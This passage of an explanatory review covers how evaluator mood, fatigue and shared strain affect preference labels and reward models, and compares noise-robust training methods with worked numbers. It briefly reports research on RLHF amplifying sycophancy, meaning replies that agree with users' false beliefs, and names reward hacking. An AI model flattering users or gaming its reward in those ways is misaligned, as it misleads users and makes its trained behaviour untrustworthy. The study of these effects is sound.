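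The method starts from a simple story about how labels arise. For each item $i$, group $k$ has a true label $T_{ik}$. Evaluator $j$, who belongs to that group, gives this label with probability $\theta_j$, the evaluator's competence. Otherwise the evaluator is careless and picks from a personal set of habits $\xi_j$, such as usually clicking "polite". The chance that evaluator $j$ gives label $a$ is therefore

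$$P(A_{ij}=a) = \theta_j\,\mathbf{1}[a=T_{ik}] + (1-\theta_j)\,\xi_j(a)$$

where $\mathbf{1}[a=T_{ik}]$ is 1 if $a$ is the group's true label and 0 if it isn't. NUTMEG then works backwards from the labels to estimate everyone's competence and each group's true labels together.

Suppose a message is either polite or rude, and an evaluator with a competence of 0.8 picks at random when careless. They give their group's true label 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 90% of the time. If they call the message rude and nobody else in their group has judged it, there is a 90% chance that "rude" is the group's true label. If a second equally competent member agrees, the chance rises to 99%. If the only label comes from someone with a competence of 0.2, the chance is 60%. These figures stay the same even if a larger group calls the message polite.

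Ivey and colleagues first tested NUTMEG on simulated data, with 150 evaluators split into an 80% majority and a 20% minority, and five labels for each of 500 items. As the two groups disagreed more often, the older methods recovered fewer of the minority's labels, while NUTMEG still recovered most of them. Its estimates of competence correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE. But NUTMEG needs enough people from each group. In a second simulation, five labels per item gave 92% accuracy for a minority of 30%, but a minority of 10% would have needed more than 15.

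The simulated evaluators largely matched NUTMEG's assumptions, so the test favoured it. The researchers then trained models on real ratings of politeness and offensiveness, grouping evaluators by gender, age, race or education. They checked how closely each model's predictions matched the spread of labels from new evaluators in each group.

For politeness, the model trained on NUTMEG's labels did best. The model trained on every evaluator's raw labels did worse than those trained on combined labels, even simple majority labels. For offensiveness, the methods did not differ significantly. According to the paper's summary, models trained on NUTMEG's labels significantly outperform the alternatives, but that was true only for politeness.

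With groups like these, NUTMEG would treat the effect of a passing mood as carelessness. If an evaluator calls blunt messages rude only when irritable, and the rest of their group calls the same messages polite, NUTMEG will lower its estimate of that person's competence.

### One person in two moods

Imagine that two evaluators, Mira and Tom, each compare long replies with short ones many times. Each is in a good mood half the time, independently of the other. The table shows how often each would pick the long reply under three explanations of their choices.

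| Explanation | All labels | By person | By person and mood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mira always prefers long replies and Tom always prefers short ones | 50% | Mira 100%, Tom 0% | Mira 100%, Tom 0% in either mood |
| Both prefer long replies in a good mood and short ones in a bad mood | 50% | Mira 50%, Tom 50% | Both 100% in a good mood, 0% in a bad one |
| Both click at random | 50% | Mira 50%, Tom 50% | Both 50% in either mood |

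If the dataset doesn't record who gave each label, all three explanations produce the same split, so one person's two moods look just like two people's opinions. Identifying the evaluators reveals the lasting difference between Mira and Tom in the first row, but only a record of mood can distinguish moods from random clicking in the last two rows.

Inter-annotator agreement doesn't help either, because kappa (agreement beyond chance) is 0 in all three rows. Repeating items would show that Mira is inconsistent in the second and third rows, but not why.

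*It's Up to Interpretation*, a 2026 ICML paper, argues that developers should align AI systems to a person's internal state, because the same text can affect the same reader differently at different times. Its studies found that different affective states led to different preferences, but combining the labels hid these differences. Standard agreement measures could not distinguish these structured differences from random noise.

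But the evaluators in these studies were language models given emotional states, not people. A model playing an irritable reader draws on how people write about irritability, so it may show a stronger or more consistent effect than a person would. The large experiments on human mood and emotion mostly found small average effects or none. The paper therefore shows what agreement statistics would miss if moods changed preferences in this way, but not whether they do.

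Researchers could look for passing states in human data without asking evaluators about their mood. They could repeat Ignatev and colleagues' approach with ten labels from the same sitting, then with ten from other days. If the same-sitting labels predicted an evaluator's next choice better, something temporary would be affecting that person's judgement. It might be mood, fatigue or the effect of recent items. Randomising the item order would help rule out similarity between neighbouring items as the explanation.

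Recording the evaluators' state would let researchers use NUTMEG with "rested" and "tired" as the groups, so that one person could belong to both. NUTMEG can filter out carelessness that differs from person to person, but it assumes that whatever a group's competent members agree on is that group's true label. If tired evaluators all choose short replies to save themselves reading, NUTMEG would record a preference for short replies as the tired group's genuine opinion.

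### When disagreement is just error

The politeness result supports a more traditional view, that some disagreement is error and a model does worse if it learns from it. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) makes the statistical argument that observed disagreement mixes real ambiguity with mistakes, so items look more ambiguous than they are. Suppose everyone who reads a birthday message carefully sees joy in it, but 10% of evaluators click "sadness" by accident. A model that reproduces the full spread of labels will learn that one reader in ten finds the message sad.

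Ghafouri and colleagues object to modelling individuals before checking that they have stable preferences to model. But they don't dismiss every unstable judgement, and a choice shaped by mood could well be one of the constructed preferences they think carry some information. They also acknowledge that nobody has shown whether filtering out or down-weighting inconsistent evaluators improves the reward model.

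Xu, Santosh and Plank argue in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* that genuine differences in judgement are worth preserving for their own sake, not just to improve a model's performance, because they reflect the diversity of human values. They exclude sloppy labels, but admit that identifying these reliably remains difficult.

The case for treating disagreement as signal is weaker for moods than for lasting differences between people. A majority vote can remove a minority's views from the training data altogether, but if a developer discards the labels an evaluator gave on one irritable day, that person's labels from other days remain. Some states last much longer, though. People who have been grieving for months may judge a condolence message differently from everyone else, and a developer who filtered out their labels as the product of a passing mood would lose the views of the people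 the message is for.

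## What happens to a reward model if mood and fatigue are treated as random error?

Developers rarely model an evaluator's mood or fatigue. More often, they assume some preference labels are wrong by chance and train the reward model to tolerate the errors. This works well for some effects of mood and fatigue and badly for others.

To separate these effects, suppose that an evaluator in state $s$ gives answer $y$ the score

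$$u_s(y) = b(s) + \beta(s)\,r(y) + \gamma(s)\,\varphi(y)$$

Here $r(y)$ is the answer's quality, meaning whatever the developer wants the reward model to learn, and $\varphi(y)$ is some other feature, such as warmth. The state can lift every answer by the same amount, $b(s)$. It can change the evaluator's sensitivity to quality, $\beta(s)$. Or it can give the evaluator a taste for or against the feature, $\gamma(s)$. For a rested evaluator, $b$ and $\gamma$ are 0 and $\beta$ is 1. If choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the chance of picking A over B is

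$$P_s(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\beta(s)\,[r(A)-r(B)] + \gamma(s)\,[\varphi(A)-\varphi(B)]\big)$$

The three functions are a way of sorting the possibilities, not measurements, and the numbers in the worked examples are invented.

### A mood that lifts every answer

The lift $b(s)$ cancels out of the second formula, so it affects ratings but not comparisons. Suppose A is better than B by 1, and an evaluator's lift varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 1. If she rates A on one day and B on another, the difference between the two lifts has a standard deviation of about 1.4, and B gets the higher rating 24% of the time. If she rates both in one sitting, A gets the higher rating.

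This matters for feedback from ordinary users. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CleanRM* that products can easily collect clicks and likes on single answers, while comparisons require users to read several. A user who would press the thumbs-up button half the time in a neutral mood would press it 73% of the time with a lift of 1. Over many users, lifts average out if mood is unrelated to which answer a person sees. Even a lift tied to the prompt, as when everyone asking about a bereavement is sad, does little harm. It shifts the scores of all answers to that prompt by the same amount, which doesn't change which answers reinforcement learning favours.

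### A tired evaluator who notices less

Now suppose evaluators are tired for half their judgements, and tiredness cuts their sensitivity to a quarter, so $\beta = 0.25$. A is still better by 1. Rested evaluators pick A 73.1% of the time and tired ones 56.2%, which averages 64.7%. The Bradley–Terry model converts that average into a gap of about 0.60.

A is still ahead, so the reward model learns the right order, but the developer needs nearly three times as many labels to be equally sure. The reward model also understates clear wins more than narrow ones. For example, it estimates a true gap of 4 as about 1.8.

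Smaller gaps between scores weaken the effect of reward in the next stage, which trains the language model to maximize reward minus a penalty for drifting from its reference copy. Multiplying every score by 0.6 has the same effect as raising the penalty weight $\tau$ by two-thirds. A developer who notices can lower $\tau$ to compensate.

Combining several people's labels reduces this kind of error. *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons* (Gooding, Werner and Cărbune, 2023) reports that evaluators comparing summaries in an early dataset agreed with each other 72% of the time, and that using the most common of three labels raised agreement to 77%. Independent random errors would produce similar figures. If every evaluator picked the better summary 83% of the time, two of them would agree 72% of the time, and one would agree with the majority of three others 78% of the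 time. But lasting differences in taste could also produce these figures, so they don't show that the errors were random.

The ranking of responses is guaranteed to hold only if fatigue weakens every influence on evaluators' choices equally. The theory behind the Swedish nurse study predicts that tired people respond less to quality but keep their habits. Suppose response A is better than response B by 0.6, but B is shorter and evaluators always give short answers a bonus of 0.5. Rested evaluators pick A 52% of the time. If fatigue cuts their sensitivity to quality to a quarter, the quality gap shrinks to 0.15 while the bonus stays at 0.5, so they pick A only 41% of the time. With half the labels from each state, A wins 47% of comparisons and ranks below B.

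The reward model can also rank responses in the wrong order if tired and rested evaluators compare different pairs. Suppose A is better than C by 1, and only rested evaluators compare them. B is better than C by 1.5, but only tired evaluators with a quarter of the sensitivity compare them, so the fitted gap is 0.375. The reward model then ranks A above B, although B is better by 0.5. A developer who sends all the emotional conversations to the end of the shift risks this error, and randomising the order of the work prevents it.

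Choices alone can't reveal the problem, because a gap of 1 at quarter sensitivity produces the same labels as a gap of 0.25 at full sensitivity. Extra information such as response time might distinguish the two cases. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) found in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* that response time helped a small transformer infer a new person's preferences when choices alone were not enough.

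### A changed taste

Suppose instead that A is better than B by only 0.2 and is also the warmer reply. Evaluators are rested for half of their judgements and pick A in 55% of them. For the other half, they are in a state that makes them dislike warmth, which lowers A's lead by 1, to −0.8, and they pick A 31% of the time. Overall, A wins 43% of comparisons, so the fitted gap is −0.28 and the reward model scores B, the worse answer, above A.

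More labels make this worse. With 100 labels, A still has about a 6% chance of winning a majority by luck, but with 1,000 labels the chance falls to a few in a million.

The ranking reverses only when the two answers' scores are close. If half the labels carry a shift of −1 against the warmer answer, that answer falls behind if it was ahead by less than 0.5, and otherwise keeps a smaller lead. If only a tenth of the labels carry the shift, the threshold falls to about 0.1. The shift doesn't affect pairs of equally warm answers.

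Shifts in opposite directions mostly cancel. If evaluators spend half their time with a shift of +1 and half with −1, A wins 54% of comparisons, and its gap shrinks from 0.2 to 0.16. Changes in taste that average to zero therefore shrink gaps, as lower sensitivity does, while other changes in taste reverse close pairs.

### Correcting for random flips

The simplest noise model says that each label starts out correct and then flips with a fixed probability $\varepsilon$, whatever the answers and whoever the evaluator. If the true chance of choosing A is $P$, the observed chance is

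$$\tilde P = (1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon(1-P)$$

Researchers often add noise to preference datasets by swapping the winner and loser in a fixed share of randomly chosen pairs. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes this as a standard protocol for representing human labels that are "noisy, subjective, or contradictory". Random swaps represent misclicks reasonably well, but usually not subjective judgements, because those depend on what the answers contain.

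Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, showed how to undo such flips on average. Let $L(y)$ be the ordinary loss for the recorded label and $L(\text{flipped } y)$ the loss if the label had gone the other way. The corrected loss is

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(y) - \varepsilon\,L(\text{flipped } y)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

To see why the correction works, suppose the reward model scores A 1 point higher than B and the true label is A. Without noise, the loss would be 0.31. If 20% of labels flip, the corrected loss is −0.02 for the 80% that stay correct and 1.65 for the 20% that flip, so the average is still 0.31.

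The correction's proven guarantee requires about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many labels, which is 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 20% and 25 times as many at 40%. The developer also has to know $\varepsilon$. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing it by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that best predicts held-out labels. If those labels contain the same errors, the value that predicts them best may not be the true flip rate.

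The same loss works for a separate reward model or for direct preference optimization (DPO), which scores an answer by how much more likely the model in training is to write it than the reference model is. An older variant, conservative DPO, adds the two losses instead of subtracting one:

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,L(y) + \varepsilon\,L(\text{flipped } y)$$

This stops the model from becoming too confident in any one label. But it further shrinks gaps that the noise has already shrunk, so it doesn't remove the noise's effect.

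Flipped labels and lower sensitivity have similar but not identical effects. In the example with a gap of 1, a flip rate of about 18% also gives the better answer a 64.7% win rate, and the corrected loss recovers the true gap. For a gap of 4, the same fatigue is equivalent to a flip rate of only 13%. If the developer still corrects for 18%, the method greatly overestimates the gap. Evaluators pick the better answer 86% of the time, but the flip model allows at most 82%, so training can keep lowering the loss by widening the gap until something else stops it.

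Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, treat random flips separately from "uncertain" labels, which they model by dividing the true reward gap by a number $\omega$ before applying the logistic function. This is the lower-sensitivity case with $\beta = 1/\omega$.

When evaluators' tastes have changed, the flip correction makes the result worse. A wins 43% of comparisons, and the correction assumes that random flips have lowered B's share of wins towards 50%. At a flip rate of 18%, it therefore raises B's lead in reward from 0.28 to 0.45.

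Other versions of DPO don't require a flip rate. *DPO-PRO* trains a model to do reasonably well even if the observed shares of people preferring each answer are somewhat wrong. This could make training more cautious about a 43% share, but that share doesn't indicate that A should have won.

### Giving each evaluator a reliability score

A single flip rate for the whole dataset treats careful and careless evaluators alike. Like NUTMEG, a method that Dawid and Skene proposed in 1979 estimates each person's reliability along with the correct labels. It guesses the correct labels from the labels people gave and their estimated reliability, updates each person's reliability according to how often they match those guesses, and repeats. In 2013, Crowd-BT extended the idea to comparisons.

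Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, brought it to language models. Let $p$ be the model's current estimate of the chance that the chosen answer is really the preferred one, and $\eta$ the evaluator's reliability. The probability that the label is correct is

$$w = \frac{p\,\eta}{p\,\eta + (1-p)(1-\eta)}$$

Suppose the model gives A a 73% chance of being preferred, but an evaluator picks B. If her reliability is 0.9, the chance $w$ that her label is correct is 77%. If her reliability is 0.6, $w$ is 36%, and training counts her choice as 36% of a vote for B and 64% of a vote for A. Her new reliability is the average $w$ across all her labels.

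The method checks evaluators against the model's own predictions, so it doesn't need several evaluators for every pair. But if the model is wrong, the method can underrate evaluators who are right. Cao and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers each evaluator's true reliability, but the proof assumes that the model's predictions already match the true preferences.

In experiments, the method generally improved four training algorithms, including DPO, on two language models. The largest gain was 7.0 percentage points in win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares answers. The method also helped on MultiPref, where the disagreements came from real evaluators.

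Reliability scores help with lower sensitivity when some people are tired much more often than others. They are less useful when the same person is sometimes rested and sometimes tired. Suppose she does half of her labels in the morning, when she is 95% reliable, and half late in the shift, when she is 60% reliable. The method gives her one score of about 78%. When she disagrees with the model as above, her label should have an 87% chance of being correct in the morning and 36% late in the shift, but the method assigns it 56% at both times. With timestamps, a developer could estimate separate scores for early and late work.

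If mood or fatigue changes the preferences of only a few evaluators, their labels will often contradict the model and lose weight. If everyone's preferences change for half of their labels, all evaluators get the same score, and the method does no better than assuming a single flip rate. If most labels come from the altered state, the model learns the altered preferences, and evaluators who don't share them get lower scores.

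### Giving each item its own flip rate

People are more likely to disagree about some answers than others. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) uses features of the answers to model the chance that a recorded preference is the reverse of what the evaluator intended. It keeps the Bradley–Terry formula for the intended choice and then applies the chance of a flip. Features of the text can show that a pair is hard to judge, but not whether the evaluator was tired.

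This kind of model can represent a changed taste if it allows the flip rate to differ by direction as well as by item. In the earlier example, the same 43% would result if 22% of the true votes for A flipped to B and none of the true votes for B flipped to A. Given those two rates, the developer could recover A's lead of 0.2.

The difficulty is finding the rates. Pan and colleagues note that noisy labels alone generally can't identify them, because a 43% share might come from flips or from people really preferring B. Their method therefore needs a small set of labels that the developer trusts. It works with single answers marked good or bad, and a model predicts two rates for each: $\mu$, the chance that someone marks a good answer bad, and $\nu$, the chance of the opposite mistake. The method uses these rates to undo the expected flips, checks how far the result is from the trusted labels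 on similar answers, and adjusts the rates to bring the two closer. It then trains the reward model with a corrected loss. For an answer marked good, this is

$$\frac{(1-\nu)\,L(\text{good}) - \mu\,L(\text{bad})}{1-\mu-\nu}$$

Pan and colleagues tested it on three datasets with simulated flips whose probability varied from answer to answer. They kept 5% of the unaltered training data as trusted labels. They measured accuracy with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

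| Dataset | Ordinary training | One flip rate for all answers | Separate rates for each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | −0.187 | 0.100 | 0.343 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.383 | 0.423 | 0.483 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.652 | 0.689 | 0.803 |

Using a single flip rate achieved between a quarter and just over half of the full method's improvement. For the safety dataset, using the improved reward model instead of the ordinary one in later training also raised the language model Qwen3-8B's safety score on HarmBench, a test of harmful requests, from 0.665 to 0.794.

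These results show that the method can remove noise that researchers added. The experiment treats the datasets' original labels as "clean", so if the people who rated HelpSteer's answers were tired or irritable, any effect on their ratings is counted as correct.

Pan and colleagues illustrate noise with a case much like the condolence replies, in which one response offers practical help, the other offers empathy, and both are appropriate. They suppose that the true preference is for practical help, so a vote from someone who values emotional support is noise, though they say that neither quality matters more in general. If they had supposed the opposite, the same method would correct the labels towards empathy. The method can correct labels that reflect a changed taste, but the corrected labels will match the taste of whoever supplied the trusted labels, including any effect of that person's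 mood or fatigue.

The next table applies each method to the two worked examples. It assumes the 18% flip rate that fits the first example, or the equivalent reliability of 82% for every evaluator.

| Method | Lower sensitivity (true gap 1) | Changed taste (true gap 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry loss | 0.60 | −0.28 |
| Conservative loss | 0.38 | −0.18 |
| Corrected loss, one flip rate | 1.00 | −0.45 |
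| One reliability per evaluator | 1.00 | −0.45 |
| Exact flip rates for each pair and direction | 1.00 | 0.20 |

None of the methods has to repair a general lift in comparisons, since it has already cancelled.

### How noisy are real preference labels?

Published estimates of noise in preference data are high. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) classifies 39% of the pairs in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences, as noisy. Im and Li cite work that puts the figure at 25% to 30%, and Cao and colleagues cite a range of 20% to 40% for modern datasets.

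These figures shouldn't be used directly as $\varepsilon$ in a flip model, because the Bradley–Terry formula already allows for inconsistent choices. If every pair had a score gap of 0.45, people would pick the lower-scoring answer 39% of the time even without misclicks. Counting those choices as flips would correct for the same variation twice.

Asking people to explain their choices may not catch the errors either. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 online workers compare pairs of answers from HH-RLHF. After four of each worker's 20 comparisons, Wu presented the rejected answer on the next page as the worker's choice and asked them to justify it. Workers didn't report the swap in 91% of these cases, and many praised details of the answer they had turned down. An evaluator who clicks the wrong button at the end of a shift could easily write a sensible reason for the wrong choice.

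### What happens when researchers add noise

Wu also trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters on HH-RLHF after randomly swapping between 0% and 50% of the labels. The smaller model's average lead for the preferred answer halved when about 16% of labels were swapped, and the larger model's halved at about 33%. The second figure is surprisingly high, because under the Bradley–Terry formula the lead should halve at 25% or earlier. A single pass through the data may have left the model short of the scores that the formula predicts.

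Accuracy barely fell. With 10% of labels swapped, the smaller model picked the preferred answer only 0.9 percentage points less often, and with 30% swapped its accuracy stayed above 61%. Lower sensitivity would produce this pattern, because the gaps between scores shrink long before their order changes, so a developer who checks only accuracy could miss the loss of sensitivity.

Randomly swapping labels also had a systematic effect, however. As the share of swapped labels rose from 0% to 30%, the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 to 0.29. The swaps were unrelated to length, but the model relied more on length once the labels were less informative. If careless clicks from tired evaluators have the same effect, they could leave a reward model with a preference for long answers that no evaluator had.

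Wu then chose which 30% of the labels to swap. Swapping labels on the clearest pairs left most of the signal intact, but swapping them on the closest pairs nearly destroyed it. With the closest pairs reversed, the smaller model disagreed with its clean version on 40% of test pairs, almost as many as when half of all labels were swapped at random (44%). This resembles a changed taste more than fatigue, because every chosen pair was reversed. But a changed taste reverses close pairs only when they differ in the relevant feature, which Wu's experiment didn't test.

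Reward models also tolerated a good deal of random noise in other experiments. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models on graded labels, such as "slightly better", and replaced some with random ones. Scores on the benchmark RewardBench were 0.804 with 25% of labels replaced, 0.757 with 50% and 0.532 with 100%. A given percentage means milder noise here than in Wu's results, since a random label is often correct. In a two-way choice, replacing 50% of labels at random flips only 25% of them.

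The same paper also tested systematic shifts in the labels, and scores on another benchmark, RM-Bench, varied only between 0.647 and 0.673. This result would be reassuring about moods if the shifts depended on the answers' content, as a distaste for warmth does, but a shift that treats all answers alike is a much easier problem.

Training tolerates more label noise when the preferred and rejected cases are more distinct. Im and Li prove, for a simplified model, that if the cases are far enough apart and there are enough of them, error stays near zero until almost half the labels are wrong. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B with DPO and two related methods on statements about an AI's behaviour, flipping 0% to 50% of the labels. Accuracy held up well on statements about willingness to make acausal trades, which the model represents very differently depending on which response is right. It fell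 much sooner on statements about a desire to remove safety precautions, where the separation was less than a third as large. Judgements of tone in two decent condolence replies are probably more like the statements about safety precautions.

The specialised methods have a mixed record. In 2024, Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews from 10,000 comparisons, with 40% of the labels flipped. DPO with the corrected loss reached an average reward of 0.99 out of 1, as good as training on clean labels, while ordinary DPO reached 0.88 and conservative DPO 0.83. When they trained a separate reward model instead, the correction raised the final reward from 0.78 to 0.94. These were ideal conditions for the method, because the labels were flipped in exactly the way it is designed to correct.

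Other results from that year suggest that robust methods sometimes do better for reasons unrelated to the added noise. In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), accuracy fell from 63.6% to 55.2% for ordinary DPO and from 66.2% to 58.8% for the proposed method, Dr. DPO, as the share of flipped labels rose from 0% to 40%. Dr. DPO was already 2.6 points ahead with no added flips, and its lead grew by only one point. The paper attributes the initial lead to noise already in the dataset, but Dr. DPO might just train better. Similarly, in *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024), ordinary DPO lost 3.5 points of win rate and the proposed method lost 3.3 when the flip rate rose from 10% to 30%.

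Discarding labels that evaluators disagree on may not help much either. In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (2024), Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues collected human preferences for simulated standing, walking and running tasks. Training only on examples with high agreement between evaluators did not meaningfully improve performance.

Not every kind of training tolerates noise as well as preference learning does. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) studied training on mathematics problems, where a program rewards the model for matching a reference answer. Noise rates of 20% to 30% measurably reduced accuracy. With 50% noise, several algorithms designed to do better still scored 3.1 to 7.3 percentage points below ordinary training on clean data.

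These added errors are easier to study than real ones because the researchers know which labels they changed. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) compared real human preferences with a programmed reward in two versions of a task where a simulated hand manipulates a pen. The human labels contradicted the reward 60% of the time in one version and 55% in the other. The paper calls this exceptionally noisy data. But random flips can't lower expected agreement below 50%, so unless the samples were small, people were probably judging the movements by something the programmed reward didn't measure. A developer who put a flip rate of 60% into the corrected loss would train the model to prefer the opposite of what people chose.

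## Can a state shared by many evaluators bias a trained model?

Strain that changes one evaluator's taste will hardly affect the reward model, but if it changes the tastes of hundreds of evaluators in the same direction, averaging their labels doesn't remove the effect. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk think this is a plausible risk, because a small number of contractors and platforms organise much of the work. Their staff may work the same hours, follow the same rules and see distressing material from the same supply.

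The paper hypothesizes that strained evaluators come to prefer replies that acknowledge the user's feelings in the first sentence, validate them without conditions, echo the user's emotional tone, and stay with the feelings for a long time before turning to practical help. It calls this pattern "survival level emotional authenticity". The reasoning comes partly from attachment theory, which describes how people seek closeness and safety when distressed. An evaluator who needs comfort may feel relieved by a comforting reply and take that relief as a sign that the reply is good.

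The strain could affect preference labels in two ways. An evaluator might label violent material for a safety project in the morning and compare chatbot answers in the afternoon, in which case their choices should change after such assignments. Or the comparisons themselves might involve self-harm and abuse, in which case choices should change as the share of sensitive prompts in a session rises.

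### From the labels to the trained model

Let $p_0$ be the chance that an unstrained evaluator picks the more validating of two replies, and let strain add $\delta$ to that chance. If a fraction $f$ of the labels come from strained evaluators, the validating reply wins a share

$$\bar p = (1-f)\,p_0 + f\,(p_0+\delta) = p_0 + f\delta$$

Suppose unstrained evaluators are evenly split, a fifth of the labels come from strained evaluators, and strain adds 15 percentage points. The overall share rises by 0.2 × 15 = 3 points, from 50% to 53%. A Bradley–Terry reward model that fits these shares exactly adds

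$$\Delta r = \log\frac{0.53}{0.47} - \log\frac{0.50}{0.50} \approx 0.12$$

to the validating reply's lead.

The next step is to train the language model to earn a high reward without drifting too far from its reference copy. If this training works perfectly, the probability of each reply is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\tau\big)$$

where $\tau$ is the weight of the drift penalty (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk write it as $\lambda$). Dividing one reply's probability by another's shows that their relative odds depend on the reference model's odds and on the gap between their scores. Adding 0.12 to the gap therefore multiplies the odds by $\exp(0.12/\tau)$. That is about 3.3 when $\tau$ is 0.1 and about 11 when $\tau$ is 0.05. A model that would otherwise have written the two replies equally often would write the validating one 77% or 92% of the time.

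So a lean of 3 points in the labels could become a lean of 27 or 42 points in the model's behaviour. But a small $\tau$ also magnifies real differences in quality. Suppose the reference model writes both replies equally often, and the less validating one should score 0.5 higher. With $\tau$ at 0.05, the trained model would favour that reply by about 22,000 to 1 without the shift and 2,000 to 1 with it. The shift mostly matters when the reward model would otherwise give the two replies similar scores.

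The effect also depends on what the model already tends to write. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that training makes a trait more common when replies with it earn more reward once the highest scores are given extra weight. The trait's frequency changes less if it is already very rare or nearly universal. Multiplying the odds by 3.3 raises a trait from 50% of replies to 77%, but from 5% to only 15%, and from 95% to 98%.

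Evaluators can even prefer validating replies in most comparisons without making the model more validating. Suppose that, for one prompt, validating replies win 55% of the votes in nine of ten pairings but only 5% in the tenth, where the validating reply contains a dangerous mistake. The average log-odds, which determine the average reward gap, are about −0.11. Light training on these rewards would make validating replies slightly less common.

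Shapira and colleagues tested the last step with replies that agree with a user's false belief, a form of sycophancy. They sampled several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more replies increased agreement on prompts where the reward model scored agreeing replies higher on average, and reduced it on the others. This supports the claim that a bias in the reward model affects behaviour, but the experiment didn't involve strained evaluators.

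Nobody has measured $f$ or $\delta$ in preference labelling. The first two rows below use illustrative values from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk. The third uses a shift of 2 points, roughly equivalent to a Cohen's $d$ of 0.05. The Swedish study estimated a difference of this small size in nurses' urgency ratings at the end of a work shift.

| Labels made under strain | Shift in those labels | Shift in all labels | Added score gap | Odds multiplied by, if $\tau$ = 0.1 | Odds multiplied by, if $\tau$ = 0.05 |
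|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15 points | 3 points | 0.12 | 3.3 | 11 |
| 10% | 10 points | 1 point | 0.04 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 20% | 2 points | 0.4 points | 0.016 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

By the same conversion, 15 points corresponds to a $d$ of about 0.34, well above any effect compatible with the nurse study's data. For the hypothesis to hold, strain would have to affect evaluators much more than an ordinary shift affected the nurses. That is possible, since the nurses were tired rather than traumatised, but it is a large assumption.

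### When a thousand evaluators count as 48

Evaluators who work together may also make similar choices. Suppose 1,000 people each judge the same pair once, in five offices of 200, and the correlation $\rho$ between two labels from the same office is 0.1. Survey statisticians measure the cost of this similarity with the Kish design effect:

$$D = 1+(n-1)\rho = 1 + 199 \times 0.1 = 20.9$$

The formula comes from the variance of the sum of $n$ labels, each with variance $\sigma^2$. If the labels are independent, the sum has variance $n\sigma^2$. Correlation adds $n(n-1)$ covariances of $\rho\sigma^2$ each, and dividing the new total by the old one gives $1+(n-1)\rho$. The 1,000 evaluators therefore provide as much information as about 48 independent ones (1,000/20.9).

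Correlation makes the shift harder to detect but doesn't change its expected size, $f\delta$. For a pair that splits evaluators evenly, the standard error of the winning share is 1.6 points with 1,000 independent evaluators and 7.2 points with these five offices, so a shift of 3 points would be easy to miss.

A developer also trains on a single dataset, in which chance differences between offices may not average out. If the five offices happen to lean towards warm replies this month, the reward model learns that lean whether or not strain has any consistent effect. With a correlation of 0.1, chance leans of this kind would often be larger than the 3-point shift in the example.

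Hiring more people in the same offices barely helps. Ten thousand evaluators in those five offices would count as about 50 independent evaluators, while 1,000 evaluators in 50 offices of 20 would count as about 345.

But the correlation of 0.1 is another invented input, and the result is sensitive to it. A value of 0.1 implies that offices judging an evenly split pair would typically differ from the overall average by about 16 percentage points. With a correlation of 0.01, they would differ by about 5 points, and the original 1,000 evaluators would count as 334 independent ones. No one has measured this correlation among people who label preferences. If someone found a high value, the cause could be shared training or culture instead of shared strain.

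### What is known about evaluators' working conditions

Most of the evidence on strain comes from content moderators, who decide whether online posts break a platform's rules. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one international company. About 24% reported moderate to severe psychological distress. The 29% who were exposed daily to content they found distressing scored 4 to 5 points higher on a 40-point distress scale than those who saw it less often.

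The high response rate makes this survey more informative than the anonymous online surveys it set out to replicate, where distressed moderators may have been more likely to answer. It still can't show that the content caused the distress, because people who are already distressed may find more content upsetting. The survey also had no comparison group of workers in a different job. Of the moderators who had moved from customer support, half said the change had improved their wellbeing.

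Estimates of distress among moderators vary widely. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) reports that an earlier survey of 188 moderators by Spence and colleagues found moderate to severe distress in 93.1%. But Spence and DeMarco report 34.6% for the earlier research they were replicating.

Savio, Balammal and colleagues (2025) provide contrary evidence in *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators*. They followed 311 moderators at TaskUs, an outsourcing company, who could use a resilience programme during paid hours. Secondary traumatic stress, which comes from exposure to other people's trauma, averaged 21.1 on a scale from 10 to 50 in the first months and 21.2 about a year later, while burnout rose slightly.

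The researchers work for TaskUs. The study had no control group, so it doesn't show that the programme protected anyone. Only 131 moderators had data at the last stage. If the most distressed had left, the average could have stayed flat while many people got worse. The company also screens applicants for their risk of psychological harm, which other employers may not do.

Reports on data work describe similar pressures. Germany's development agency GIZ (2026) describes short contracts and software that monitors keystrokes, errors and productivity in real time. Equidem's *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025) reports severe psychological harm, based on interviews with 113 moderators and data labellers in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines.

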